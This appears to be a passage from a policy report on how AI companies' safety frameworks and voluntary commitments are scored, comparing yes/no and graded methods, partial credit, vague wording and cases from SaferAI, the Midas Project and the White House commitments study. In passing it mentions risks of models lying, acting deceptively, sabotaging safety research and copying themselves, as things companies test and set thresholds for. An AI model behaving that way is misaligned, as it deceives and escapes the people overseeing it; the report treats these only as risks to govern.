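Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gaps have different causes. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so an AI company that wants better governance can copy them. G42, for instance, scored 90% for its formal risk committee of managers, while nine of the other companies scored 0%. In risk analysis, even the peer ceiling is low, perhaps because nobody has yet developed good methods for AI. Every company scored 0% on the criterion for a fully numerical risk tolerance.

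The peer ceiling is a useful answer to companies that say higher scores are unrealistic, because at least one company has already put each of its promises in writing. But promises are easier to write than to keep, and 16 of the 65 highest scores belong to companies outside the group that SaferAI considers the leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such companies may face less pressure to keep their promises.

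There is also a statistical reason to treat the 54% as slightly too high. The peer ceiling takes the best of twelve companies' scores on each criterion, so one overly generous score can raise it. An overly strict score usually has no effect, because another company's score sets the ceiling instead.

### The case for grading, and where the levels blur

Stelling and colleagues argue that detailed public scores put pressure on companies to improve and show them where to start. They also hope to rescore later versions of the frameworks by the same method to see whether the promises get stronger. Answering 65 yes/no questions and publishing the reasons would serve most of these purposes too. The external audit scores show more clearly what grading adds. If a yes required a regular outside check on whether the company follows its framework, OpenAI would get the same 0 as Nvidia, even though OpenAI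 promises outside tests of its security and safeguards and Nvidia does not.

SaferAI separately chose to measure companies against nuclear power and aviation because regulators, investors and the public may expect safety frameworks to offer the kind of assurance they get in other dangerous industries. A benchmark based on what AI companies already do would hide the shortfall. However, a reader who sees a score of 34% will probably think of a failed exam, while Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also concede that managing AI risk well may require methods that no other industry has developed.

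The main objection to the scale is that words such as "partially" and "moderately" have no sharp boundary between them. Stelling and colleagues accept this and say reasonable scorers might disagree, particularly where a framework is ambiguous.

On risk tolerance, for example, Google DeepMind got 10% and Amazon got 25%. Google DeepMind's framework links its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" and Amazon's refers to "severe public safety risks", but neither defines its phrase, and both leave the reader to infer a tolerance from a list of dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind may have scored lower because it explicitly declines to set a tolerance for the risk that a model pursues aims of its own, but Amazon's framework doesn't cover that risk at all. A second scorer could easily have given the two companies the same score.

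The difference between Anthropic's 75% and G42's 90% on external audits is also a close call. Both companies promise roughly annual outside checks on compliance, but Anthropic states that its reviews cover procedure and not outcomes, while G42 doesn't state such a limit.

Small changes in a criterion's wording can also affect scores. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) contains July 2025 scores for five companies on what appear to be earlier versions of SaferAI's criteria. One criterion required a company to define its risk tolerance in words for "most" risks, and Meta and xAI both got 90%. The later ratings required this for "all" risks, and Meta got 75% and xAI 50%, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept the same scores. xAI had replaced its draft framework in the meantime, so its drop could have several causes. SaferAI doesn't list Meta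 among the companies that updated their frameworks during the analysis, so Meta's drop most likely came from the new wording or from a stricter reading of the same document.

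## Promises kept in part

When SaferAI changed "most" risks to "all" risks, it was changing how much credit a company gets for doing part of what a criterion requires. Every scorecard needs a rule for this, and there are five common ones:

- All parts: the company gets the point only if it meets every part of the promise.
- Any part: the company gets the point once it meets one part.
- Splitting: the scorer turns each part into its own yes/no item and adds up the answers.
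- A third answer: the scorer can answer "partial", usually for half a point.
- An intermediate level: the scorer places the company on a graded scale, as SaferAI does.

Wang and colleagues used the first two rules in the same study of the White House commitments. Companies had promised that their red-teaming would give significant attention to five groups of risks, including cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. A company had to cover all five to get the point for coverage, so the strictness of the rule depended on how carefully the scorers checked each one. Amazon tested its models for safety, security, privacy and fairness, among other things, but got a 0 because the team found no evidence that it tested for self-replication or for the effects of giving models access to tools. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point. The published reason for Anthropic's point doesn't mention tool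 use or self-replication either, although the team credited Anthropic elsewhere for reporting tests of autonomous replication.

For the promise to protect children, any constructive step was enough to earn the point. Meta got it for working with Thorn, a nonprofit that fights child sexual abuse, and with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, even though the encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Eleven of the 16 companies got this point, compared with two for red-teaming coverage. The wording of the promises explains part of the difference, since only the red-teaming promise has a list to check against. But the same table shows both results as ones and zeros, even though a company can get a zero much more easily for red-teaming.

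The choice of scoring rule matters just as much for the Seoul commitments. Commitment IV covers halting both development and deployment, so a framework that sets conditions for halting only one of them fails if the rule requires every part and passes if any part is enough.

### A third answer

Ranking Digital Rights has scored technology and telecommunications companies since 2015 on how well they respect their users' rights. Its indicators consist of smaller elements, and researchers choose one of five answers for each element. Ranking Digital Rights' *2020 Research Process* gives the points:

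| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Yes (full disclosure) | 100 |
| Partial | 50 |
| No (the company has a disclosure, but it leaves out what the element requires) | 0 |
| No disclosure found | 0 |
| Not applicable | Excluded from the score |

"No" and "no disclosure found" both earn nothing, but having two answers keeps an inadequate policy apart from a missing one.

"Partial" is less clear because it has two meanings. A researcher can choose it when a company meets some aspects of an element but not others, or when the disclosure "is not comprehensive enough" to cover everything the element requires. A company that does half the job well and a company that does the whole job superficially both get 50. The category also covers everything from almost no disclosure to almost full disclosure. In a late review step, Ranking Digital Rights staff compare the answers for each indicator across all the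 companies, which probably catches some of the inconsistencies.

### One promise, three companies

Commitment VI of the Seoul text is short enough to test all five rules on. It requires companies to adhere to commitments I–V, including by developing internal accountability and governance frameworks, continuously reviewing them, assigning roles and responsibilities, and providing sufficient resources.

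In an invented example, Company A publishes a detailed governance framework and explains exactly who is responsible for what, but never mentions reviews or resources. Company B has one vague sentence on each of the four parts. Company C describes its governance framework, yearly review and assigned roles well, but says nothing about resources.

Suppose that a single sentence is enough for a yes on any part. For the third answer, the scorer asks one question about the whole commitment and uses Ranking Digital Rights' definition of "partial". For the intermediate level, the scorer uses SaferAI's seven levels. The scores out of 100 are:

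| Rule | Company A | Company B | Company C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parts | 0 | 100 | 0 | B, then A and C |
| Any part | 100 | 100 | 100 | All tie |
| Splitting | 50 | 100 | 75 | B, C, A |
| A third answer | 50 | 50 | 50 | All tie |
| An intermediate level | 50 | 25 | 75 | C, A, B |

The same Company B policy ranks first under two of the rules and last under another. Splitting gives it credit for touching on everything, but SaferAI's scale puts it at 25% because it gives so little detail.

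The intermediate levels depend on the scorer's judgement. Company C gets 75% if the scorer considers the missing resources a minor gap. A scorer who thinks a governance framework is worth little without staff and money would call the gap important and give Company C 50%, the same as Company A.

A stricter cut-off would change the results as much as a different rule does. If a part counted only when the company described it in enough detail for an outsider to check, Company B would get 0 on all four parts. Splitting would then give 50, 0 and 75, the same order as the graded scale. No company would pass under the all-parts rule, and only Companies A and C would pass under the any-part rule. Yes/no scoring therefore favours thin policies when the cut-off is low, but not necessarily when it is high.

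The rules also give companies different reasons to improve. With the low cut-off, Company C could go from 0 to 100 under the all-parts rule by adding one sentence about resources, while Company A would gain nothing by adding only a review. Under the any-part rule, none of the three has a reason to do more. With a single question and a third answer, all of them stay at 50 until they do every part properly. With splitting, companies gain points for each additional part, but Company B already has full points and gains nothing by replacing its vague sentences with real procedures. With the third answer, it would gain points only after replacing all four, while on the graded scale it could gain points for replacing one or two.

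The all-parts rule is closest to what people normally mean by keeping a promise. Someone who promises four things and does three hasn't kept the promise. But under this rule, a promise with more parts is harder to keep. If a company has an 80% chance of meeting any given part, independently of the others, it has a 41% chance of meeting all four parts of commitment VI. Commitment II, on thresholds, can be split into seven parts, and the company has a 21% chance of meeting them all. A government that spelled out its commitments in detail would therefore see more companies fail than one that left them general.

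### How fine a split can get

A promise split into enough yes/no items can be scored as finely as on any graded scale. If the items have equal weight, k of them give k + 1 possible totals, because a company can meet any number from none to all k. Four items give five totals (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%). Six give seven, as many as SaferAI's scale has levels, and the White House study's 30 indicators give 31.

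The total shows how many parts a company met, but not which ones. Four yes/no answers can combine in 16 ways, six of which give a total of two. For commitment VI, some combinations are impossible because a company can't review a governance framework that it doesn't have. That leaves 12 combinations, four of which give a total of two. A company without a governance framework also loses two points for one gap.

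The total also does not reflect how well the company met each part. One remedy is to ask whether the company addresses each part at all, and then whether it does so in enough detail for an outsider to check. Commitment VI then has eight items and nine possible totals. Companies A and B each get four of the eight points, and Company C gets six.

Giving each part a yes, a partial or a no produces the same percentages (50, 50 and 75). A "partial" is in effect a yes to the easier question and a no to the harder one. Asking two questions has the advantage of making the scorer write down both cut-offs. But it still gives Companies A and B the same score, and arithmetic cannot show whether two parts done thoroughly are worth as much as four done thinly.

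### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, applied two of these approaches to the Seoul commitments. It assessed whether each company had fulfilled every component of the promise and also gave letter grades. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker went online on 10 February 2025, the first day of the Paris summit, and covered the original sixteen signatories.

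In its announcement, the Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled all components of their commitments. That count includes companies that fulfilled some components, but it is easily misread as meaning that ten companies did nothing. The International Telecommunication Union (2025), a UN agency, breaks down the tracker's results in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*: six companies fully met the commitments, four partially met them and six fell short.

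Those figures can be reported in three ways. 38% of the signatories pass if they must meet every part of the commitment, and 63% pass if meeting any part is enough. If partial compliance earns half a point, the average score is 50%.

Ten of the sixteen companies had published a framework by then, counting xAI's draft, so the six that fell short are probably those that hadn't published one. If so, Meta and xAI are among the four partial cases, and Mistral is among the six that fell short.

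The letter grades were much less favourable. Six companies got an F, and no company, including those that had fulfilled every component, got higher than Anthropic's B-. A framework could evidently contain every required component without being good. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

Tyler Johnston, the group's executive director, warned readers against taking the grades too seriously. In a post on the forum LessWrong, he called the tracker "one opinionated take" on the quality of the commitments as written and, where there was evidence, as implemented. Combining writing and implementation in one letter makes the grade hard to interpret, because a company that ignores a strong policy could get the same C as one that faithfully follows a weak policy.

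Johnston planned to update the tracker as companies released or changed their policies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) later reported that eight of the twenty signatories had not kept the promise to publish a framework, including all three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, Zhipu AI and 01.AI). That total matches METR's list if IBM's summary of its existing practices and Samsung's on-device framework both count as failures. If IBM and Samsung each received half a point instead, the signatories' overall score would rise from 60% to 65%.

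The share of signatories without a published framework barely changed, from six of sixteen (38%) in February to eight of twenty (40%) in November. The eight were the same six original signatories and two of the four newcomers. The Midas Project had counted ten failures out of sixteen (63%) in February because it required every component. The later count required only a published framework, so comparing the two counts wrongly suggests that the signatories improved.

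### Promises that don't apply

Sometimes a company hasn't done part of a promise because that part didn't apply to it. Eight of the 16 companies in the White House study made no audio or visual models, so they had nothing to watermark. Wang and colleagues gave each of them the full four points for watermarking by default. The other eight averaged about 84% on watermarking, compared with the reported average of 92% for all 16.

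Anthropic was one of the companies that got the four points by default. There are three ways to treat them:

| Treatment of the four items | Anthropic's score |
|---|---|
| Count them as met | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Leave them out | 20 of 26 (77%) |
| Count them as not met | 20 of 30 (67%) |

Google, which does make image and video models, earned its watermarking points and scored 77% overall. Anthropic leads Google by about three percentage points if the default points count, but the lead nearly disappears if the scorer leaves those items out.

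Default points help low-scoring companies the most. A company that met only seven of its 26 applicable items would gain ten points, rising from 27% to 37%, while Anthropic gained three.

Leaving the items out, as Ranking Digital Rights does, seems the fairest option. But companies are then scored on different sets of questions, and each has a reason to argue that a difficult question doesn't apply to it. Ranking Digital Rights limits this by distinguishing questions that don't apply to a company from those it has trouble satisfying. If a country's laws prevent a company from disclosing something, the company still loses the points, and the report on its results discusses the legal situation separately.

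A similar argument could arise over the Seoul commitments. In the full text kept by AGORA, they apply only to "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A signatory whose models are well behind could claim that it has no frontier models and so nothing to assess. That may justify leaving out the items on testing individual models. It is a weaker excuse for not publishing a framework, since the framework was supposed to be the main public result of the commitments the company chose to sign.

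Other parts of the commitments apply only after a specific event. A company must have a process for dealing with a model that crosses a threshold, but nobody can check whether the company follows that process until a model crosses one. Until then, "not yet tested" would be a more accurate entry than a 1 or a 0.

### Late compliance

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version. It missed that deadline too, according to the Midas Project, as Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. The final version is dated 20 August, more than six months after the Paris summit began.

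A scorecard based only on current documents won't show that a company published late. By September 2025, both xAI and Amazon had frameworks, and SaferAI's level descriptions don't lower a score for lateness. This is reasonable if the aim is to judge the quality of the frameworks, since publishing late doesn't make a document worse. But the Seoul promise included a deadline, and a company that published in August didn't keep that part of it.

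Yes/no items handle dates well, because a company either published by a given day or didn't. The simplest approach is to use one item for publishing by the deadline and another for publishing at all. xAI would get the second point but not the first, unless the scorer accepts a draft. Deducting marks for lateness from a quality score would be worse, because readers couldn't tell a good late framework from a mediocre one that was on time.

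Nvidia is a harder case. It signed on 7 February 2025, and its framework is dated 17 February, about a week after the summit opened. By the wording of the promise Nvidia was late, but it took only ten days, while the original signatories had almost nine months. MiniMax and 01.AI also signed on 7 February and had three days. A scorer could give late signatories as much time from the day they joined as the original signatories had. This would make Nvidia very early, but it would also change a deadline that the four companies knew about when they signed. Keeping the original deadline and printing the signing date next to the answer is probably better.

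Lateness is harder to define for promises without a date. Commitment VI requires companies to review their governance "continuously", so a scorer who wants to mark a review overdue has to choose an interval, such as a year, that the companies never agreed to.

### Some models, some risks

A company can also follow its policy for some of its models and not others. For indicators about a particular model, Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model, and acknowledged that the commitments might cover other models too. This keeps the work manageable, but the score doesn't measure compliance for the rest of a company's products.

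The gap can also affect a company's leading model. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without any safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Outsiders therefore can't check whether xAI ran the tests, though the missing report doesn't prove that it skipped them.

If a company releases five frontier models in a year and publishes risk assessments for four of them, a scorer who counts models would give it 80%. A scorer who looks only at the flagship would give it 100% if the flagship was assessed and 0% if it wasn't. Commitment I requires an assessment before a company deploys "that model or system", so it covers every frontier model. The all-parts rule, which gives credit only if every model is assessed, best fits this wording. It also fits the commitment's purpose, because four careful assessments don't reduce the danger from the fifth model.

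A policy can also cover only some of a company's models. TipRanks' *xAI misses deadline for AI safety framework amidst criticism* reports that critics faulted xAI's February draft for applying only to models not yet in development. A scorer who asked only whether xAI had a policy would have answered yes, even though the draft left out the models people were already using.

Risk coverage is harder to count because the Seoul text refers to "severe risks" without listing them. The White House text named the areas that red-teaming should cover, so the scorers could check for each one. Scorers of the Seoul commitments have to write their own list. A framework that deals with biological weapons and cyberattacks could cover two of the three risks on one scorer's list and two of the five on another's.

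Counting a framework's own headings is unreliable because companies can group risks differently. In its August framework, xAI (2025) covers two major categories, malicious use and loss of control. The first is broad enough to include both biological weapons and cyberattacks, which another company might list separately. A scorer should fix a list of specific risks before reading any frameworks, then check each framework against that list, whatever headings the company uses.

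## Vague promises and vague policies

The Seoul commitments use the vague phrase "severe risks", so a scorer has to decide what would fulfil the promise. A company's own policy can also be vague. For example, xAI writes that it "may utilize" its thresholds, and the scorer has to decide whether that sentence binds xAI to anything. A scorer can settle the meaning of a vague promise before reading any company's documents, by writing one definition that applies to every company. Vague policies take more work because each company hedges in its own way.

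### Obligation and precision

A distinction from the study of treaties helps with both problems. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) examines how far international agreements resemble law, and treats obligation and precision as separate qualities. Obligation is how firmly a rule binds the parties, and precision is how clearly it defines what they must do. Both come in degrees, and an agreement can have one without the other. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer is legally binding, but most of its commitments are very general. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is moderately precise, but explicitly not legally binding.

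The Seoul commitments are voluntary, so they carry no legal obligation. But safety frameworks also use the kinds of wording that weaken obligations in treaties. The UN climate convention requires countries to act only after considering their own priorities and circumstances, and the phrase "as appropriate" gives AI companies much the same freedom. Under the International Monetary Fund's rules, members need only "endeavor" to follow certain policies, which is similar to a company saying it "aims to" share information.

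Obligation and precision can combine in four ways, and the frameworks contain examples of all four:

| Passage in a safety framework | Obligation | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft commits to re-evaluating its models at least every six months | High | High |
| Amazon "will apply appropriate safeguards" when a model crosses a threshold | High | Low |
| OpenAI lists "potential safeguards" in some detail without committing to use them | Low | Fairly high |
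| Google DeepMind's safety cases (its arguments that a model is safe enough) "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Low | Low |

Amazon's sentence has a firm verb but still leaves the company a lot of room, because Amazon decides which safeguards are appropriate. That kind of vagueness is harder to spot than a word like "may". Precise rules aren't always strict. Abbott and colleagues point out that a driver who normally goes 50 miles an hour might slow down for "drive slowly" but not for a 55-mile-an-hour limit.

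They also classify agreements in a table that, like this one, rates each quality as high or low. They concede that the table makes intermediate forms hard to show, but keep it as a useful shorthand. Yes/no scoring also makes intermediate cases hard to show, and could be defended in much the same way.

### Making a vague promise decidable

The White House commitment to empower trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse of a company's products, doesn't specify what empowering them involves. Wang and colleagues turned it into a two-part test. The company must identify such a team, and its documents must indicate that the team has adequate resources, the authority to address risks, or both.

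Only Google and Inflection passed. Both had built trust and safety assessments into their pre-launch process for models and had authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. Adobe described an AI ethics engineering team it had set up four years earlier, but the scorers found no clear evidence that it had empowered its trust and safety staff. Amazon described training its employees on fairness and privacy, but the scorers didn't count this.

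The test makes the promise decidable, though not entirely precise, because someone still has to judge whether a team's resources are adequate.

The promise to protect children is at least as vague. It could mean preventing a model from generating sexual abuse material or monitoring how young children use a chatbot. For promises like this, the team gave the point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard. They thought they couldn't defend a stricter standard when the White House hadn't made clear what it wanted, because a company could have objected, with some justification, that it had never agreed to that standard.

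The minimum standard also explains why Meta got the point for its work with child protection groups despite the encryption on its platforms. The team credited steps in the right direction even where a company's other conduct worked against them, so that every company faced the same baseline. Deducting for encryption would have required the scorers to decide how much it counts against a partnership. It would also have penalized Meta for something that arguably advances privacy, which the commitments promise in the same sentence as protecting children.

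Still, a 1 for protecting children means only that Meta did something to protect them. Most readers would probably take it to mean more.

The minimum standard doesn't make all vague promises equally easy to keep. Eleven of the 16 companies got the point for protecting children, but two got the point for empowering their teams, even though both promises come from the same sentence and are about equally vague. The difference in scores is probably due as much to the tests as to the companies.

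Companies also interpret vague promises in their own favour. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but the scorers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce said its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, fulfilled the promise to encourage third-party reporting. It didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems, so the scorers gave it no point.

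These problems led Wang and colleagues to question whether such high-level commitments are meaningful. They recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. For example, a promise to test models could specify how much testing the company will do. The details could go in an appendix to keep the main text readable.

This is good advice for whoever drafts the next set of commitments, but it may be hard to follow. Abbott and colleagues argue that vague wording in treaties is usually deliberate. Sixteen companies from several countries might not have signed a more precise text in Seoul.

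### The open words in the Seoul text

The Seoul text, as kept by AGORA, has plenty of wording as open as "protecting children":

| Words | Commitment | What the scorer has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| "severe risks" | II | Which harms count, and how large they must be |
| "adequately mitigated" | II | How much risk may remain |
| "deemed intolerable" | II | Who makes the judgement |
| "trusted actors" | II, VII | Whether anyone besides governments qualifies |
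| "in the extreme" | IV | Whether this adds a condition |
| "sufficient resources" | VI | How much money and how many staff |

The phrase "in the extreme" introduces the promise not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations can't keep its risks below the thresholds. The phrase could just describe that situation, or it could mean that the company has to stop only if the situation is also extreme in some further way, which would make the promise much weaker. A scorer should choose a reading before looking at any framework. The first seems more natural because the sentence already states the condition for stopping.

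The verbs also vary in strength. Companies "will" set out thresholds, but the thresholds "should" be defined with input from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate". A company that consulted nobody has done less than the text recommends, but it is debatable whether it has broken a promise.

The Seoul text leaves each company to define what is intolerable, but adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." This reduces some of the vagueness about thresholds, because scorers can check whether a company has supplied a definition that outsiders could verify, rather than having to define intolerable risk themselves.

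The drawback is that companies will be measured against different standards. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI counts misuse as catastrophic if it causes more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The financial figures differ by a factor of at least a hundred, so when another company writes "severe" without a number, a reader can't guess the order of magnitude.

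Stelling and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks typically describe the risk a company will tolerate with words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without conditions for checking whether it has stayed within that limit. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on putting numbers on their capability thresholds, often because they used phrases like "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much help to an attacker is meaningful.

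### What a hedged policy binds a company to do

As a general rule, SaferAI scores "we may consider" lower than "we will". The reasoning is that a framework is supposed to set out, before a danger arises, what a company will do, so that staff, regulators and the public can examine the plan. A company that says only that it might act gives them little to examine.

xAI's February 2025 draft framework committed the company to notifying law enforcement "immediately", but the August version reads "we may notify". Under the rule, this and similar changes lowered xAI's scores on four criteria, including escalation procedures and information sharing. On a yes/no indicator, xAI would have scored 1 both times if the framework only had to cover notifying law enforcement, but would have dropped from 1 to 0 if it had to commit xAI to doing so.

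Discretion matters most in decisions to pause. By METR's yes/no count, eleven of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment, development or both, and only Cohere's has none. SaferAI's criterion requires a clear policy of stopping development until controls are sufficient. No company scored above 50% on it, and eight scored 25% or less.

The four companies at 50% fell short in different ways:

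- OpenAI commits to halting development at its Critical threshold, but doesn't address withdrawing a model already in use.
- Anthropic commits to pausing the training of more capable models, but its language on deployment is weaker.
- Meta commits to stopping development, but only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios.
- xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

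xAI's score is hard to reconcile with SaferAI's own rule. OpenAI's wording commits it to act, while xAI's merely allows it to, and both got 50%. Perhaps xAI got credit for covering systems already in use, which OpenAI left out. If so, the score combines a gap in coverage with a weak verb, and a reader can't tell from the number which company has which problem.

A company can also keep discretion by reserving the final decision for itself. OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, "make the ultimate determination". Many arms control treaties have a similar clause, which lets a country withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Abbott and colleagues note that such a clause is softer because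 the country itself judges whether the condition is met.

Some clauses depend on what competitors do. Google DeepMind assesses dangerous capabilities relative to "widely available" models, and Meta's phrase "uniquely enable" has a similar effect. Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor developed the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would also publicly acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in arguing for US regulation.

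These clauses are hard to score because their practical meaning can change while the text stays the same. If one company releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, the other companies' promises may then require less of them. Stelling and colleagues report concerns that standards could fall across companies in this way. They also cite the Frontier Model Forum's reply that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage. A low score for pausing wouldn't show whether a company's safeguards depend on its competitors, so a scorer could reasonably assess that separately.

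### When a company and its critics read the same sentence differently

In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI treated the model as having High capability in cybersecurity in its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, for example to prevent them from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026).

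OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, and that the extra safeguards applied only when a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work autonomously for long periods. But it also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report.

The dispute would be hard to score in either format. A yes/no scorer has to pick one reading of the policy and decide whether OpenAI kept it or broke it. On a graded scale, the scorer could give the framework 50% for an ambiguous requirement, but that would judge the drafting without settling whether OpenAI had done what it promised. The clarification in the safety report may help with the next model. For this one, a scorer should record that OpenAI explained the wording only when it released the model.

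### The case for discretion, and the role of outside audits

Companies have a serious reason to keep some freedom, since nobody knows yet which safeguards will work on models that don't exist. Microsoft says in its framework that it describes capability thresholds in words because they "offer important flexibility across different models and contexts" while the understanding of AI risk is still developing. The Seoul text also provides for companies' approaches to evolve, as long as they publish the changes and their reasons. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may suit a framework meant mainly to help the company learn. Such wording is a bigger problem if regulators and the public are supposed to hold the company to the framework.

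Technical uncertainty is a better excuse for low precision than for low obligation. A company that doesn't know which safeguards will work can still promise not to release a dangerous model until it has found some that do. Uncertainty therefore doesn't explain why a company writes only that it "may" use safeguards. Competition is a better reason for such weak wording, but a company that relies on that reason should say so.

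Outside audits can make vague wording less of a problem. US antitrust law bans conspiracies "in restraint of trade", an imprecise phrase that courts have interpreted through a body of precedent. Abbott and colleagues observe that in most international agreements, the parties interpret vague rules themselves. AI companies usually do the same with their own frameworks.

An independent auditor who can inspect what the company does provides some of the missing scrutiny, so SaferAI credits outside audits on some criteria even without a firm public commitment. But a company can hedge its promise of an audit too. OpenAI commits to having outsiders test its safeguards if it considers this necessary and if "high quality third-party testing is available", which leaves the company most of its discretion.

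### Three sentences under both formats

Suppose that three companies publish the following invented sentences:

- **Company A:** "If a model poses severe risks, we may consider delaying its release."
- **Company B:** "If a model poses severe risks, we will delay its release."
- **Company C:** "If a model passes more than half of the cyberattack tests listed below, we will delay its release until new safeguards bring it under half, and we will publish the results."

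B is more binding than A, and C adds precision. The table shows how each scores on three possible yes/no questions and on SaferAI's scale. Two careful scorers might well choose different levels on that scale.

| Scoring method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the policy mention delaying a release? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Does it commit the company to a delay? | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Does it commit the company to a delay on a condition outsiders can check? | 0 | 0 | 1 |
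| SaferAI's seven levels | 10% or 25% | 25% or 50% | 75% or 90% |

With a yes/no item, the scorer decides how to treat "may" once, when writing the question. If the question requires a commitment, "may consider" gets a 0 in every framework. On the graded scale, the scorer has to weigh the wording again for each company, along with everything else in the passage. SaferAI's rule gives "may" a lower score than "will" but doesn't specify how much lower, so one company could lose 15 points and another 40 for the same hedge.

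Abbott and colleagues describe the same difference in law. Legislators decide in advance what a speed limit forbids, while courts decide what a ban on reckless driving forbids when they apply it to a particular driver. A cut-off is like the speed limit, and a level description is like the ban. SaferAI's published reasons and its checks across companies partly serve to keep scores consistent, as precedent does for court rulings, though xAI's 50% for pausing suggests that they don't catch every inconsistency.

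A yes/no item removes the vagueness only if it is precisely defined. The White House team's test for trust and safety teams includes the word "adequately", so the scorers had to decide what that meant for each of the 16 companies. The team also said that the commitments' ambiguous wording was a core source of disagreement between its scorers.

Setting one cut-off for every company also means that a badly placed one affects them all. Under the strictest of the three questions, A and B both get 0, and A would still get 0 if it changed "may consider" to "will". Under the loosest, C gets no credit for being the only company whose promise an outsider could check.

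A scorer can avoid both problems by asking about obligation and precision separately. Company A gets two zeros, B gets a 1 for obligation only, and C gets a 1 for each. A fourth company that published a detailed list of optional safeguards would get a 1 for precision only. Its total would equal B's, so the scorecard should show the two answers side by side.

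## Documents that exist but are of poor quality

A promise can be binding and precise and still do little for safety. One example is xAI's rule that a model must lie less than half the time on the MASK benchmark. Before scoring a document with rules like this, a scorer has to decide what a good score should mean.

### Four things a score can certify

A good score can mean that a document exists, that it covers the required topics, that its measures would work if the company followed them, or that the company does follow them. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls the last two effectiveness and adherence.

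Anyone can confirm that a document exists, and a careful reader can list the topics it covers. Judging whether the measures it describes would work takes expertise and often test results. Checking whether the company follows them takes evidence of the company's conduct, most of which is private.

| What the score certifies | Yes/no scoring | Graded scoring |
|---|---|---|
| The document exists | Counts of Seoul signatories with a published framework | Rarely needed (SaferAI grades only companies that have published) |
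| It covers the required topics | METR's table of nine elements | SaferAI's 65 criteria, which also reward detail |
| Its measures would work if followed | Strict cut-offs, on a few narrow questions | The Midas Project's letter grades, in part, and the rubric by Alaga and colleagues |
| The company does what it promised | The study of the White House commitments, on public evidence | The Future of Life Institute's report card, in part |

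Both formats have mostly measured the first two, probably because a published document is enough evidence for them.

### Writing quality into the cut-off

A yes/no indicator can take quality into account if earning the point requires some visible sign of it. In 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index gave a company a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities" of its model. Wan and colleagues decided that this rewarded useless answers, such as describing a language model as capable of "text generation", so the 2025 indicator requires a list of the capabilities that the company specifically optimised for during post-training, the stage after initial training when the company refines the model's behaviour.

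Earlier editions of the index had no clear rule for deciding whether outsiders could repeat a company's tests. Since 2025, the index has counted a test as reproducible only if the company releases the code and the prompts (the questions it puts to the model). Separate indicators apply this rule to tests of capabilities, risks and safeguards.

The new rule addresses a weakness in companies' reporting. Wan and colleagues found that companies test their main models extensively but often publish too little about their methods for anyone else to repeat the tests. However, the rule covers only one aspect of quality, so a company could still get the point by releasing the code and prompts for a very easy safety test.

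Some kinds of quality are much harder to write into a cut-off. Another indicator in the 2025 index is whether the company discloses its risk thresholds. By that definition alone, a threshold of 50% lying on MASK counts as much as one of 1%. A scorer could require a threshold below 5%, but would then have to defend both the 5% and the choice of MASK as the test.

A stricter cut-off also has a cost, which is that a good document just below it scores the same as no document. Suppose that one company publishes all its prompts, a detailed account of its method and full results, but keeps the code private because it runs on internal software. Another publishes a single headline figure. Both get a 0 for reproducibility, although outsiders could learn far more from the first. (A higher bar also lowers scores when companies haven't changed, which complicates comparisons between years.)

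The index reduces this problem a little with a separate question on whether the company tested the model before release and published the results when it was released. But both companies can get that point, which leaves their scores equal. The scorer would need separate questions about prompts and code to tell them apart.

### What a high level on a graded scale means

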